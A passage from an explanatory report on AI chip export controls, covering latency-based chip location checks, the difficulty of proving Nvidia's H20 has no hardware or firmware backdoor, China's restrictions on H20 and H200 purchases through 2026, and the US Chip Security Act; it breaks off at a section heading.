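Here v is the speed of the signal and RTT is the round-trip time. The formula subtracts the time the chip spent preparing its reply, and divides by two because the signal travelled both ways. Signals in optical fibre travel at about two-thirds of the speed of light in a vacuum, or 200 km per millisecond. If 4 milliseconds remain after subtracting the processing time, the chip is at most 200 × 4 / 2 = 400 km away.

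Suppose the landmark is in Singapore and the chip should be there too. A reply from Shenzhen, about 2,600 km away, would take at least 26 milliseconds through fibre, so a 4-millisecond reply rules Shenzhen out. It does not show that the chip is in Singapore, because the Malaysian state of Johor, which has many data centres, is just across a narrow strait.

Congestion, a roundabout cable route or a deliberate pause by the owner would lengthen the round trip and widen the circle in which the chip could be. A smuggler could use such a delay to make a nearby chip look distant, but that is seldom useful. The owner has no similar way to shorten the round trip, because the chip needs the number in the message before it can prepare its answer, and passing the message on to a chip elsewhere adds travel time. A smuggler therefore cannot make a distant chip look nearby without breaking one of the method's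 assumptions.

One of those assumptions is the signal speed. Radio and laser links through air or space carry signals at almost 300 km per millisecond, so if the owner could use such a link for the whole route, the same 4 milliseconds would allow a distance of 600 km. A checker who wants a bound that holds in every case must use the higher speed and accept a larger circle.

Processing time is another possible source of error. If the checker subtracts 3 milliseconds but the chip answers in 1, the calculated limit will be 200 km too short, and the chip may be outside it. The checker can avoid this by subtracting only the shortest time in which the chip could respond. Each extra millisecond the chip takes then adds 100 km to the limit, so a slow or irregular signing process makes the result less precise. This is a good reason to want firmware written for the purpose, even though Hopper chips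 can already sign reports.

The method also assumes that the secret key has never left the chip. Anyone who copied the key could answer from a computer beside the landmark while the chip ran in another country. To address this risk, *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, by Tee and Happel, proposes identifying a GPU by physical characteristics of its hardware instead. Their prototype recognised GPUs with up to 100% accuracy, although the tests were small.

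The signature still gives better evidence of a chip's identity than a label does. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe the American indictment of three men linked to the server maker Super Micro on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly involved showing inspectors dummy servers that carried the maker's labels and serial-number stickers but could not have signed the landmark's number.

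In practice the circles are often much larger than the true distance, because internet traffic takes detours and waits in queues. *AI Compute Governance Verifying AI Chip Location*, a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with a limit of 6 milliseconds. At the full speed of fibre, a chip could answer in time from 600 km away. But if delays on the real network average 0.03 milliseconds per kilometre travelled, it could do so only from within 100 km of the landmark, and an honest owner 300 km away would fail the check.

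More landmarks narrow down the chip's location, because it must lie where all their circles overlap. AI Frontiers cites research suggesting that fewer than 500 landmarks could give good accuracy worldwide. Accuracy also depends heavily on where the landmarks are. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) says the measurement is typically very imprecise but could be highly precise with a landmark very close to the chip. A buyer worried about exposing a secret site should ask who may place landmarks and how close to the site they may be.

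In 2026, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, compared the signal-delay method with the alternatives. Its researcher Jacob Feldgoise told Tavenner, in *Should We Track AI Chips?*, that the team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspection and signal delay passed. GPS, video inspection and inventory software were not secure enough, and some of the rejected methods were also not accurate or verifiable enough. Feldgoise said the delay method still has serious limitations, and his account gives no radius in kilometres.

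IAPS considers locating a chip by delay much less precise than using GPS. An Nvidia official quoted in *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* said the company's version was about as accurate as other internet-based location services. Such accuracy should usually be enough to tell Singapore from mainland China, but not Hong Kong from Shenzhen.

Delay measurements also give the checker no information while a chip is in a crate or a warehouse, as Avellar and Grunewald point out, and smugglers can divert chips before anyone switches them on. The same is true of a chip that its owner keeps offline. The checker then has only the missing reply as evidence, and the cause could be a smuggler, a cautious military laboratory or a broken cable.

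### Whether a seller can prove that no backdoor exists

Proving that the H20 has no backdoor would be harder than proving that it has one, which would take a single reproducible example. An examiner would have to rule out every place a backdoor could be, including places the examiner had not thought of. In its denial, Nvidia called for independent validation but did not name anyone who had validated the H20. Even if it had, the value of the result would have depended on what the validator could inspect.

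Reading the source code is the most familiar kind of inspection. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, explained its weakness in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Programmers write source code, and a program called a compiler translates it into instructions for the machine. Thompson described a compiler that recognises the Unix login program and adds a secret password during translation, so the password never appears in the login program's source code.

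A reader of the compiler's source would still notice the trick, so Thompson made the compiler also recognise its own source code and put the malicious instructions back whenever someone compiled it. He could then delete them from the source. Anyone who used the altered compiler to build a new one from the clean source would get another altered compiler, with no trace of the tampering in any source file. Thompson concluded that checking source code cannot protect people from tools they do not trust. He added that tampering is harder to find at lower levels, and almost impossible to find in microcode, the instructions built into a processor.

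David A. Wheeler later developed a defence called diverse double-compiling. An examiner builds the suspect compiler's source with an independent compiler, uses the result to build the same source again, and compares the output with the suspect compiler bit by bit. A match rules out Thompson's trick unless the independent compiler contains it too. The examiner needs the full source code, but Nvidia has published only the source for its kernel driver and attestation tools, and keeps its firmware and much of CUDA closed.

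If Nvidia let a Chinese laboratory read all the firmware's source code, the laboratory would also have to build the firmware itself and confirm that the result matched the version Nvidia had signed. Britain's inspectors of Huawei equipment had difficulty with this step. The laboratory could then use attestation to check that an H20 was running that version. But the chip computes the firmware's fingerprint itself, using startup code and circuits that Nvidia designed. A successful review would therefore establish what the chip's firmware does, assuming the hardware reports it accurately.

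### Looking for hidden circuits

An examiner can check the hardware by dissolving or polishing away a chip layer by layer, photographing each layer with an electron microscope and comparing the images with the design. In *Red Team vs. Blue Team*, Puschner, Moos and colleagues (2023) publicly tested this method on four real chips with smallest features of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres. They could not add circuits to finished chips, so one team made small changes to the design files instead, creating 40 differences between the designs and the chips. The other team had to find these from microscope images without knowing where to look.

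The searchers found 37 of the 40 changes. The three they missed were all on the 28-nanometre chip, which had the smallest features of the four. They also raised about 500 false alarms among more than 1.5 million standard cells, the small ready-made circuits from which designers build a chip. This is encouraging for chips of that size, since a person can look through 500 suspicious spots.

An H20 would be far harder to check. Nvidia's Hopper chips have about 80 billion transistors, made with a process several generations finer than 28 nanometres. At the same error rate, a chip with a billion standard cells would produce more than 300,000 false alarms. Better equipment might reduce the error rate, but smaller features tend to raise it.

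Puschner and colleagues also assumed that the design was clean and looked for changes made in the factory, so their method doesn't address China's question. A buyer that suspects Nvidia has to suspect the design as well, and a chip with a backdoor in its design would match the design files perfectly. To check the design itself, the buyer would need those files from Nvidia and would have to understand what billions of transistors do.

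Because imaging destroys the chip, a buyer can examine only a sample. If someone had altered 1% of a large shipment, taking apart 100 randomly chosen chips would miss all the altered ones 37% of the time. The buyer would have to destroy 299 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. If someone had altered only the chips bound for one laboratory, tests on other buyers' chips would not reveal the change.

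In 2013 Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues showed in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that someone could sabotage a circuit by altering the impurities in its transistors, leaving the layout and wiring unchanged. Others soon found that an electron microscope can reveal such alterations with the right preparation, so the technique makes detection harder but not impossible. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026) examines how far ordinary standard-cell libraries allow hidden changes.

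Tests that leave the chip whole can also miss malicious changes. *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) discusses chips that test themselves and compress the results into a short signature. Different results occasionally produce the same signature, so a skilled attacker can design a change that passes. Examiners can also measure signals that a chip gives off, such as its power use. The 2015 paper estimates that this typically reveals hidden circuits no smaller than a thousandth to a ten-thousandth of the original design. In a chip with 80 billion transistors, even the better figure would let a circuit of 8 million transistors go unnoticed, and a simple off switch needs far fewer. Adding circuits that watch for tampering doesn't solve the problem, because whoever alters the chip during manufacture can alter those circuits too.

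*Infra-Red, In-Situ (IRIS) Inspection of Silicon* (2023), by the hardware designer Andrew "bunnie" Huang, proposes giving up some detail to inspect a chip without damaging it. Silicon is partly transparent to infrared light, so a modified digital camera can photograph a chip's circuits through its back. The image is too coarse to show single transistors on a modern chip, but it can reveal large additions. Combining it with self-tests makes it harder for an attacker to hide a circuit that fakes the test results. The method is also inexpensive, so a buyer could use it to compare the chips in a delivery and spot a few that differ. Like other imaging, it cannot show whether a function that Nvidia put in every H20 is harmless.

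### Isolation and monitoring

A buyer can also control what reaches the chip without knowing everything the chip does. If H20 servers have no path to outside networks, they cannot receive commands or send reports over the internet. The buyer must also isolate the servers' management controllers and carefully check updates that staff bring in by hand. Full isolation is impractical for a cloud service, because customers need some connection to the machines they rent, but an operator can reduce the exposure by placing the GPUs behind other servers and allowing only approved connections.

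Isolating the chip from outside networks protects against tracking better than against shutdown. It completely blocks location checks that rely on network delay, but a timer or an expired licence could still stop the chip.

Traffic monitoring is a weaker check, but it is easier to combine with normal business. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes attaching devices to the cables between chips, servers or racks to log a random sample of the data passing through, and using sensors to record power use. This equipment is meant to let countries check each other's compliance with a treaty, but a suspicious buyer could use something similar to watch for unexpected messages.

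A random sample of traffic will usually catch a steady stream of data but can easily miss one short message. If the data is encrypted, the monitor may record its destination and size but not its contents. Turning on confidential computing makes inspection harder for a buyer that distrusts Nvidia, because it encrypts much of the traffic between the GPU and the main processor. Even months of clean logs would not rule out that the chip could send a suspicious message or respond to a command it had not yet received.

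A buyer can isolate and monitor its chips without Nvidia's help, but a useful review of the source code or circuits requires files that only Nvidia can supply. A Chinese company with H20s already in its data centre could therefore do a good deal on its own to reduce the risk of tracking. It could do much less about a dormant shutdown function, beyond keeping spare hardware from another supplier.

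Nvidia could only partly meet the CAC's demand for supporting materials. It could have documented its update system, opened its firmware or helped a laboratory to check a sample, and each step would have left fewer places where a backdoor could be hidden. Chinese laboratories needed to find only one backdoor to show that the chip was compromised. Nobody has published an example, which is some evidence against a crude backdoor that sends regular reports, but much weaker evidence against a small circuit that has never switched on.

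## What Chinese buyers did, from the H20 to the H200

When the CAC summoned Nvidia in July 2025, Chinese companies wanted more H20s than Nvidia had in stock. In late 2026 they were still trying to buy Nvidia's AI chips, and Chinese officials were still deciding how many they could have. The companies and the officials often wanted different things, so a refusal by one is weak evidence of what the other feared.

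### The H20 after the summons

Nvidia was reported to have ordered 300,000 H20s in the week of the summons, and a source told Reuters that strong Chinese demand had prompted the order. Nvidia had planned to rely on existing stock, according to the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle (2025). Deutsche Welle later put the H20's performance at 15–30% of the H100's, which would make the order equivalent to 45,000 to 90,000 H100s in computing power. It also said the H20 brought in 80% of Nvidia's revenue in China despite its lower performance.

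The official notices discouraging H20 purchases became public on 12 August. Bloomberg Government reported that they had gone out "over the past few weeks", so some may have preceded the summons. Because the notices focused on government and national security work, private companies still had some room to buy the chip for ordinary commercial uses.

Even so, very few H20s reached China. Nvidia said in its *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025), held on 27 August, that some Chinese customers had received American licences but that it had not shipped anything under them. By the time it filed its report for the quarter to 26 October, Nvidia had earned about $50 million from licensed H20s, around 1% of its China sales in the quarter to 27 April.

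Colette Kress, then Nvidia's finance chief, said in November that sizable orders had "never materialized" because of geopolitical issues and growing competition in China, according to Motley Fool's *Nvidia Q3 2026 Earnings Call Transcript, November 19, 2025 (NVDA)* (2025). "Geopolitical issues" could refer to actions by either the Chinese or the American government. American officials expected a share of the proceeds but had not published a rule for collecting it, so Washington may have caused some of the delay.

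Nvidia's revenue from customers headquartered in China, including Hong Kong, was $2.97 billion in the quarter to 26 October 2025, against $8.14 billion a year earlier. It totaled $13.64 billion over the previous two quarters. These figures are only a rough guide to H20 sales because they cover every product, including gaming cards and car chips, and the customers may have used some of them abroad. Nvidia had also just switched from counting revenue by billing address to counting it by headquarters, so its older published figures for China are not comparable. But Chinese companies spent almost $3 billion on Nvidia products in a quarter when they bought hardly any H20s, which rules out a general boycott.

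### Instructions that went beyond the H20

In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the CAC had told companies including ByteDance and Alibaba to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, a less powerful card that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, and to cancel their orders. Several companies had planned to buy tens of thousands of the cards. The instruction went further than the August notices because it applied to private companies' ordinary business.

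In November Reuters reported guidance that new data centres with any state funding should use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30% complete had to remove foreign chips they had already installed, or drop plans to buy them. The guidance applied based on state funding rather than the sensitivity of the work, so it would cover a publicly funded centre that rented computing power to shops and universities, but not a private company's own data centre that held sensitive data.

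### The H200 and two sets of approvals

In December 2025 President Donald Trump said the United States would allow sales of the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20 from the same Hopper generation. Chinese officials called emergency meetings and told large technology companies to pause their orders, according to *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* (Khawam, 2026). By March 2026 the officials had given some companies conditional approval, reportedly on the understanding that they would also buy Chinese chips.

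The US rule that BIS issued in January capped each chip's shipments to China at half its US sales. Khawam reports that even this cap would have let in nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents, roughly twice what Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier, trailed Nvidia in performance and manufacturing scale.

The United States granted the first licences in February 2026. In its report for the quarter to 26 April, Nvidia said it had earned nothing from them and did not know whether China would allow any imports. By May, Washington had licensed about ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent and JD.com. Each purchase also needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency.

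In July The Information, a technology publication, reported that Chinese officials had told companies they could buy limited numbers of H200s to train AI models. Officials might approve fewer than 200,000 chips in total. They wanted companies to use Chinese processors first for inference, which means running a finished model for its users. These details come from *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne.

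ByteDance and Tencent each received about 10,000 H200s that summer, which may have been the first sizeable deliveries to the mainland. Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries* reports this, citing the Financial Times. The American licences reportedly allowed each company up to 100,000, but Chinese regulators wanted most of those chips kept off the mainland and directed buyers to Hong Kong, which lacked the power supply to run them.

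| Quarter ending | Nvidia's sales of H20s or H200s to China | What the two governments had done |
|---|---|---|
| 27 April 2025 | $4.6 billion | The United States required a licence for the H20 from 9 April |
| 27 July 2025 | None | The United States had not yet issued H20 licences |
| 26 October 2025 | About $50 million | The United States issued licences; China discouraged purchases |
| 25 January 2026 | No H200s | The United States announced H200 sales but had not issued licences |
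| 26 April 2026 | None | The United States issued H200 licences; China had not cleared imports |
| 26 July 2026 | Less than $0.9 billion | China began to allow limited purchases |
| 25 October 2026 | $2.4 billion | China allowed several companies about 10,000 chips each |

The zero for the quarter to 27 July 2025 reflects the American restriction, not a Chinese refusal, because the quarter ended before the summons. A year later, in its report for the quarter to 26 July 2026, Nvidia said that the Chinese government was restricting H200 sales and that it could not sell all the chips it had licences for. It took a $0.4 billion charge for surplus H200s in the first half of that financial year. For the following quarter, Nvidia (2026) told investors to assume no revenue from AI processors sold to Chinese data centres, but then sold $2.4 billion worth.

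At the start of November 2026, about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong for permission to enter the mainland, according to two people who spoke to Reuters. By Khawam's estimate, which may be too high, that stockpile held about a third more computing power than Chinese factories would make in the whole year. Nvidia had probably not yet sold most of it. The company's licensed H200 sales up to late October came to less than $3.3 billion. Spread over 600,000 chips, that is under $5,500 each, and an H200 costs many times that.

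Nvidia then stopped shipping licensed Hopper products to China. Kress, who became interim chief executive after Jensen Huang resigned the week before, announced the halt on 17 November without giving a reason or saying whether it was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026) quoted Nvidia's new chair, Harvey Jones, as saying that national security was "making major changes in our marketplace". The US government had issued new export rules a day earlier, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). The halt is therefore poor evidence of what Chinese buyers wanted.

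In October 2026 Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a weaker product that complied with American export rules. At list price, the cards would cost over $35 billion, more than seven times Nvidia's H20 sales in the quarter to 27 April 2025. Chinese officials could still block the imports, as they had blocked the RTX Pro 6000D.

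### The H200's route through the United States

A security objection to the H200 would have had stronger grounds than the CAC's case against the H20. The American licences required each chip made in Taiwan to pass an inspection in the United States before it went to a Chinese customer, which would give American agencies a chance to alter the chips or their boards. Attestation could show the buyer whether the firmware still matched a version that Nvidia had approved, but it would not reveal an extra component on the board.

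Such a fear would have been plausible. In August 2025, Deutsche Welle ran a Chinese-language headline citing sources who said the United States had hidden location trackers in AI chip shipments.

But the main accounts of why Chinese officials held back the H200 do not mention tampering. The Reuters stories attribute the restrictions to officials' reluctance to depend more on American technology. Khawam also cites bargaining, support for the domestic industry and dislike of a 25% tariff, which the United States charges because the chips enter the country for inspection. China's industry ministry and its planning agency did not answer Reuters' questions, so officials may have had worries they kept private.

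The tariff seems a weak reason for the buyers themselves to refuse, because Nvidia said it had been unable to pass any of the cost on to its customers. Chinese officials might still have disliked a trade that sent money to the US Treasury.

### Five explanations for the refusals

Analysts and journalists have offered several explanations for China's restrictions, and more than one could be true. The explanations predict different things about when officials would impose restrictions, which chips and uses they would restrict, and when the restrictions would end.

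| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| Fear of control | The strictest limits on secret or essential work, for every American chip with similar features, until the risk falls |
| Support for domestic chips | Limits where Chinese chips can do the work and exceptions where they cannot, starting when American restrictions ease |
| Bargaining | Limits that ease after a concession from Washington |
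| Offence at Lutnick's remarks | A quick reaction, aimed at the H20, that fades |
| The H20's limited performance | Weak orders even without official pressure, and eager acceptance of a better chip |

The H20's limited performance explains little of what happened. Chinese companies bought $4.6 billion of H20s in a single quarter and wanted more in July. The chip also sold elsewhere. Nvidia (2025) reported about $650 million of unrestricted H20 sales in the quarter to 27 July, none of them to customers based in China. When the much faster H200 became available, Chinese officials restricted that too, while the country's largest internet companies ordered millions of weaker graphics cards. The H20's weakness may still have made it easier for officials to give up, since China lost less computing power than it would have with a better chip.

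Howard Lutnick, the US Commerce Secretary, made the offending remarks in mid-July 2025. He told CNBC that the administration had reversed its ban so that China would remain "addicted" to American technology, as quoted in Quartz's *China questions Nvidia over fears of security risks with its H20 chip*. The Financial Times reported the following month that some senior Chinese leaders had found his comments insulting and that regulators had responded by discouraging H20 purchases. The timing fits, because the summons came about two weeks after the remarks. Offence may well have affected when officials acted and how publicly. But it does not easily explain why they were stricter about government work than commercial work, or why 600,000 units of a different chip were kept out of the mainland more than a year later.

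The events of 2025 fit a bargaining strategy better than those of 2026 do. Khawam thinks Chinese officials probably discouraged H20 purchases partly to press for better chips, and the United States offered one within five months. But the offer may have had other causes, since Trump made it after a summit with China's president, Xi Jinping, and months of lobbying by Huang. Chinese officials could also put pressure on Nvidia through antitrust measures. Fortune (2025) noted that China has often used such measures to retaliate against export controls, and that officials were asking whether Nvidia's compliance with those controls discriminated against Chinese customers.

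Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Khawam's readers early in 2026 that China's refusal to admit the H200 was "almost certainly a negotiating tactic". He reasoned that Chinese companies badly needed the computing power. They did, but Chinese officials kept limiting imports for most of the year after Washington made the concession. They might have been holding out for Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips. But if China responds to every concession by demanding a bigger one, McGuire's explanation fits almost any outcome and is hard to test.

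A policy of supporting Chinese chipmakers explains more of the details. Officials reserved the H200 for training, where Chinese chips were furthest behind, and steered inference towards domestic processors. They tied approvals to purchases of Chinese chips and kept foreign ones out of state-funded data centres. Such a policy is also consistent with the timing. The American licence requirement kept the H20 out of China between April and July 2025, so Chinese officials needed their own barrier only when Washington removed the American one.

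Huawei's limited output weakens this explanation. If Chinese factories could already sell every AI chip they made, keeping out H200s would not increase Huawei's sales that year, and it would leave Chinese laboratories with less computing power. Officials might have accepted that loss for later benefits, such as getting developers to write software for Huawei's chips instead of CUDA, or assuring investors that a new factory would have customers. Wei Shaojun, vice chairman of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, told state media that imports were a way to catch up and would not weaken China's commitment to developing its own technology. AJ Kourabi of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, likewise thought China was trying to become self-sufficient while getting the best chips it could.

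Fear of vendor control best explains why the August notices were strictest about government and national security work. It may also explain the distinction between training and inference. A company whose chips stop during training can usually restart from a saved copy of the model, but if they stop during inference, its customers lose the service at once. A cautious official would therefore keep foreign chips out of inference first, but so would an official who only wanted to help Huawei.

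China's treatment of the H200 is harder to explain by a fear of hidden functions. The chip belongs to the same generation as the H20 and very probably has the same kinds of signed firmware and attestation. Americans also handled the chips on their way to China. Yet officials let in tens of thousands of H200s without publishing any security finding. Sending the rest to Hong Kong would not have put them beyond Nvidia's reach either, since a firmware function works as well there as in Shenzhen.

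Fear of control is also easy to confuse with fear of losing supplies. In April 2025 the United States stopped H20 sales with a letter, without using anything inside the chips. Another letter could cut off a company that depends on Nvidia's next generation of hardware, even if the chips it already owns are free of vendor control. Most reports of Chinese officials' concern about "dependence" seem to refer to this risk, which would remain even if Nvidia proved that the H20 has no kill switch.

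Several of these motives probably played a part. Support for domestic chips explains the most about 2026, when officials rationed the H200 according to what Chinese companies could not yet do without it. Fear of vendor control adds little to that explanation, but it explains the particular caution about government work in August 2025. Bargaining and offence may have influenced the timing that summer.

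### Smuggled chips and private buyers

Private companies needed permission to buy through official channels, so they had less freedom to reveal their views there. The unofficial market gives some idea of what buyers would do if they didn't need permission.

Reuters reported in November 2026 that Chinese buyers who could not get enough authorised chips had turned to intermediaries and indirect routes. By the end of October, a mainland seller was asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, roughly three times the price a year earlier. Servers with Blackwell chips, which the United States did not allow Nvidia to sell to China, were on offer for more than 20 million yuan. These figures are asking prices from one person and do not show how many servers anyone bought.

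Demand extended beyond private companies. EconoTimes' *Hong Kong H200 Inventory Awaits Shipment* (2026) describes a university procurement result from 21 October that listed two H200 cards at 437,350 yuan each. The American licences went to companies, so the cards may have reached the university through a reseller or an indirect route.

Smuggled chips should worry a buyer who takes vendor control seriously. The US government has more reason to track or disable them than it does licensed chips, and unknown people could have tampered with the smuggled chips in transit. The buyer also cannot expect Nvidia to honour a warranty. Buyers who pay high prices for these chips either think hostile control is unlikely or consider the chips worth the risk.

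This evidence has limits, however. Nvidia made the H20 mainly for China, which is why Yuyuan Tantian argued that a shutdown function in it would harm few others. Nvidia sells H200s and Blackwell chips around the world, and a hidden switch in them would endanger American customers as well, so a Chinese company could reasonably trust a smuggled Blackwell chip more than an H20. Smuggling also attracts the least worried buyers, and the price of an H200 server does not reflect the distrust of buyers who refuse all American hardware, as a military laboratory might.

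High prices mostly reflect scarcity. They suggest that many buyers badly wanted Nvidia's chips, but they do not show how likely those buyers thought a shutdown was.

### When a buyer should take the risk

A simple model can show why a company and a state agency might reach opposite decisions about the same chip, even if they agree about the danger. Let A be the money a buyer gains by using the foreign chips instead of its best alternative. Let p be the chance that someone uses the control against the buyer while it depends on the chips, and L the loss if that happens. The buyer should take the foreign chips if

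A > p × L, which is the same as p < A / L.

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the chips give a private AI laboratory an advantage worth $30 million, and a shutdown would cost it $300 million in lost work and customers. The laboratory should buy if it thinks the chance of a shutdown is below 30 / 300, or 10%. A state agency might gain the same $30 million but stand to lose $3 billion, because a shutdown would interrupt a public service or expose secret work. It should buy only if it thinks the chance is below 30 / 3,000, or 1%.

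If both think the chance is 3%, the laboratory expects to lose $9 million and buys the chips, while the agency expects to lose $90 million and refuses them. Both are acting rationally and sincerely. The August 2025 guidance put special emphasis on government work, as one would expect if officials reasoned this way.

The gap would be wider if the agency's work made it a more likely target. The agency might also gain less from the foreign chips. If slower Chinese chips could do most of its work, reducing A to $5 million, its threshold would fall to about 0.17%.

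The model also shows why a government might overrule companies that have judged their own risk correctly. Suppose 100 laboratories like the one above buy the chips. Together they gain $3 billion and could lose $30 billion. If all their chips stopped on the same day, the damage might spread to banks, hospitals and other customers and cost the country another $70 billion. No laboratory counts that extra loss, because its own purchase barely changes the total. The government's threshold is then 3 / 100, or 3%. If the chance of a shutdown is 5%, every laboratory should want to buy and the government should want to stop them all.

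But an outsider cannot infer p from a refusal alone, because the government may be protecting its domestic chip industry as well as guarding against vendor control. Suppose it believes that each laboratory's foreign purchase does $25 million of damage to that industry. The net advantage to the country falls from $30 million to $5 million, and the threshold for one laboratory falls from 10% to about 1.7%, even before counting any wider damage. If the damage to the industry were more than $30 million, the government would refuse the chips even if it were certain that nobody could ever control them. The two motives can also reinforce each other, because a government already close to refusing for industrial reasons needs very little fear of vendor control to refuse.

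A private laboratory that ignores official guidance may lose contracts or future approvals, and it should subtract that loss from A. This is one reason the very low H20 sales after August 2025, when American licences were available again, are weak evidence that private buyers had become afraid of Nvidia.

The model treats p as known and fixed, but nobody can calculate it from past cases, and it would probably rise in a military crisis, just when a shutdown would do the most harm. It could also rise as China bought more chips, since the control would then be a more useful weapon. A buyer who cannot estimate p may reasonably give more weight to the worst outcome than the formula does, especially if the loss would be irreversible.

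Buyers can also reduce L, though doing so has drawbacks. They can isolate the chips from outside networks, keep spare Chinese processors, or use the foreign chips only for work that can tolerate interruption. None of this helps much if Nvidia stops selling, a risk the model leaves out.

The formula describes a single choice between buying and refusing, but most buyers can mix suppliers. A laboratory's first 10,000 H200s might add a great deal to its research while leaving its main services on other hardware. Another 90,000 would bring smaller gains and make a shutdown far more damaging. A government that weighed each batch this way could approve a small number of chips and refuse the rest. Chinese officials did roughly that in the summer of 2026, although a government mainly protecting Huawei might have set the same quotas.

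## The Chip Security Act and location checks on exported chips

When the CAC complained in July 2025 that American lawmakers wanted tracking on exported chips, the main proposal was the Chip Security Act, which no committee had yet voted on. Its House sponsors then rewrote it several times, and by early December 2026 congressional leaders had agreed to attach it to the annual defence bill. Most of the sponsors' changes gave exporters more time and choice, and they also removed the passage that came closest to a remote shutdown.

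### The bill as introduced

Representatives Huizenga, a Republican, and Foster, a Democrat, led the House bill, which AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025) dates to 15 May 2025. FDD Action (2026), an advocacy group that endorsed the bill, lists four Republicans and four Democrats as original sponsors.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *Chip Security Act* defines the chips it covers by their entries on the Commerce Control List. The main entry, 3A090, is for chips above certain performance thresholds, and 4A090 is for computers that contain them. The bill as introduced covered the H100 and H200. It probably did not cover the H20, which was below those thresholds and which the U.S. government had restricted by letter rather than by changing the list.

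The bill would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require "location verification" on every covered chip before export. The rule would have applied to exports to all foreign countries, including allies, and to later transfers between owners abroad. The bill left the method open, allowing software, firmware, hardware or physical mechanisms that were feasible on the day it became law.

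Companies with an export licence would also have had to tell BIS promptly if they obtained credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, was in the hands of a different user, or had been tampered with. Tampering included any effort to disable or circumvent the location check, so an exporter might have had to report a cautious buyer that cut its servers off from outside networks.

Commerce could also check for itself who owned a chip and where it was, and keep a record of each exported chip's location and user.

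Within a year of enactment, Commerce would have had to study further mechanisms, including ways to prevent tampering, to verify a chip's workload (what it is computing), and "to modify the functionality" of illicitly acquired chips. If the Secretary of Commerce judged any of them appropriate, Commerce would have had to require them within two years of finishing the study.

### How the sponsors changed it

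A U.S. House of Representatives draft dated 15 July 2025 already counted on-site audits as a security mechanism. The CAC summoned Nvidia two weeks later, so the Chinese reaction cannot explain that concession. On 29 August Huizenga had another draft ready, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–8* (2025), for that year's defence bill. It extended the 180-day period to a year, left out the study of ways to modify smuggled chips, and contained a clause about kill switches.

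The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a revised bill on 26 March 2026 (House Foreign Affairs Committee, *Chairman Mast, HFAC, Advances Chip Security Act*, 2026) by a vote of 42 to 0 (wtfvote.us, *Chip Security Act*). In June, Huizenga offered a further revision as an amendment to the next defence bill (U.S. House of Representatives, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026). The table compares this revision with the bill as introduced and the committee's version. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026) quotes the main provisions of the committee's version.

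| | May 2025, as introduced | March 2026, passed by the committee | June 2026, proposed for the defence bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for basic checks | 180 days | One year | One year |
| What the check must establish | Where the chip is | Whether someone has illegally diverted it to a "destination of concern", as far as practicable | The same, as far as Commerce's own recommendations support it |
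| Accepted methods | Any mechanism that verifies location | Audits, signal checks and other options | Audits, company certifications, signal checks and other options |
| Reports of diversion or tampering | Exporters must report credible information | Commerce's final rule must require reports | Commerce's final rule may require reports |
| Further mechanisms | Commerce must require any that it finds appropriate | Commerce may require them | Commerce may require them |
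| Remote disabling | Not required, but a possible result of the later study | Neither required nor forbidden | Neither required nor forbidden |

The change from locating a chip to detecting diversion matters a good deal to buyers. In the June text, a destination of concern is a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, or any other country that Commerce names. If Commerce accepted its security, an American company with a data centre in Malaysia could comply without changing its chips, by certifying regularly that it still controls all of them.

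A Chinese company would have fewer options. The certification has to come from an American company, its subsidiary or another organisation that Commerce considers reliable. On-site audits are possible in principle but have proved difficult in China, which leaves timed signals between the chip and a trusted server. Commerce may also set different requirements for different regions and companies. The less Washington trusts a buyer, the more likely the check is to run on that buyer's chips, and such buyers will often distrust Washington too.

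The June text also limits the law to products designed or marketed for data centres and excludes ordinary processors and network switches. It adds products "functionally equivalent or substantially similar" to the listed ones, which might include a chip like the H20.

Commerce would have to start an assessment on the day of enactment, report to Congress within 210 days, propose regulations within 270 days and issue a final rule within a year. If the amendment became law in December 2026, exporters might not have to comply until December 2027. Commerce could waive the requirements if, among other conditions, they placed an undue burden on American competitiveness, but it would have to give Congress 30 days' notice and a detailed quantitative justification.

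Rehman, who supports the bill but disclaims legal expertise, thinks these deadlines are far too long. The study of enhanced mechanisms is due two years after enactment, and any resulting requirement could come up to two years after that, so stronger checks could take about four years. Rehman also thinks the bill should require random audits instead of "periodic" ones, because a company that knows when the auditors are coming can move the evidence. This criticism is fair, since smugglers have allegedly fooled inspectors with dummy servers, but Commerce could still choose to make its audits random.

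Under the June text, a chip that failed a check would keep working at full speed, even if it had been smuggled into Shenzhen. Commerce could require the exporter to report the failure, after allowing a reasonable time for repairs, and could penalise anyone who had broken the export rules.

### Whether the bill requires or forbids a kill switch

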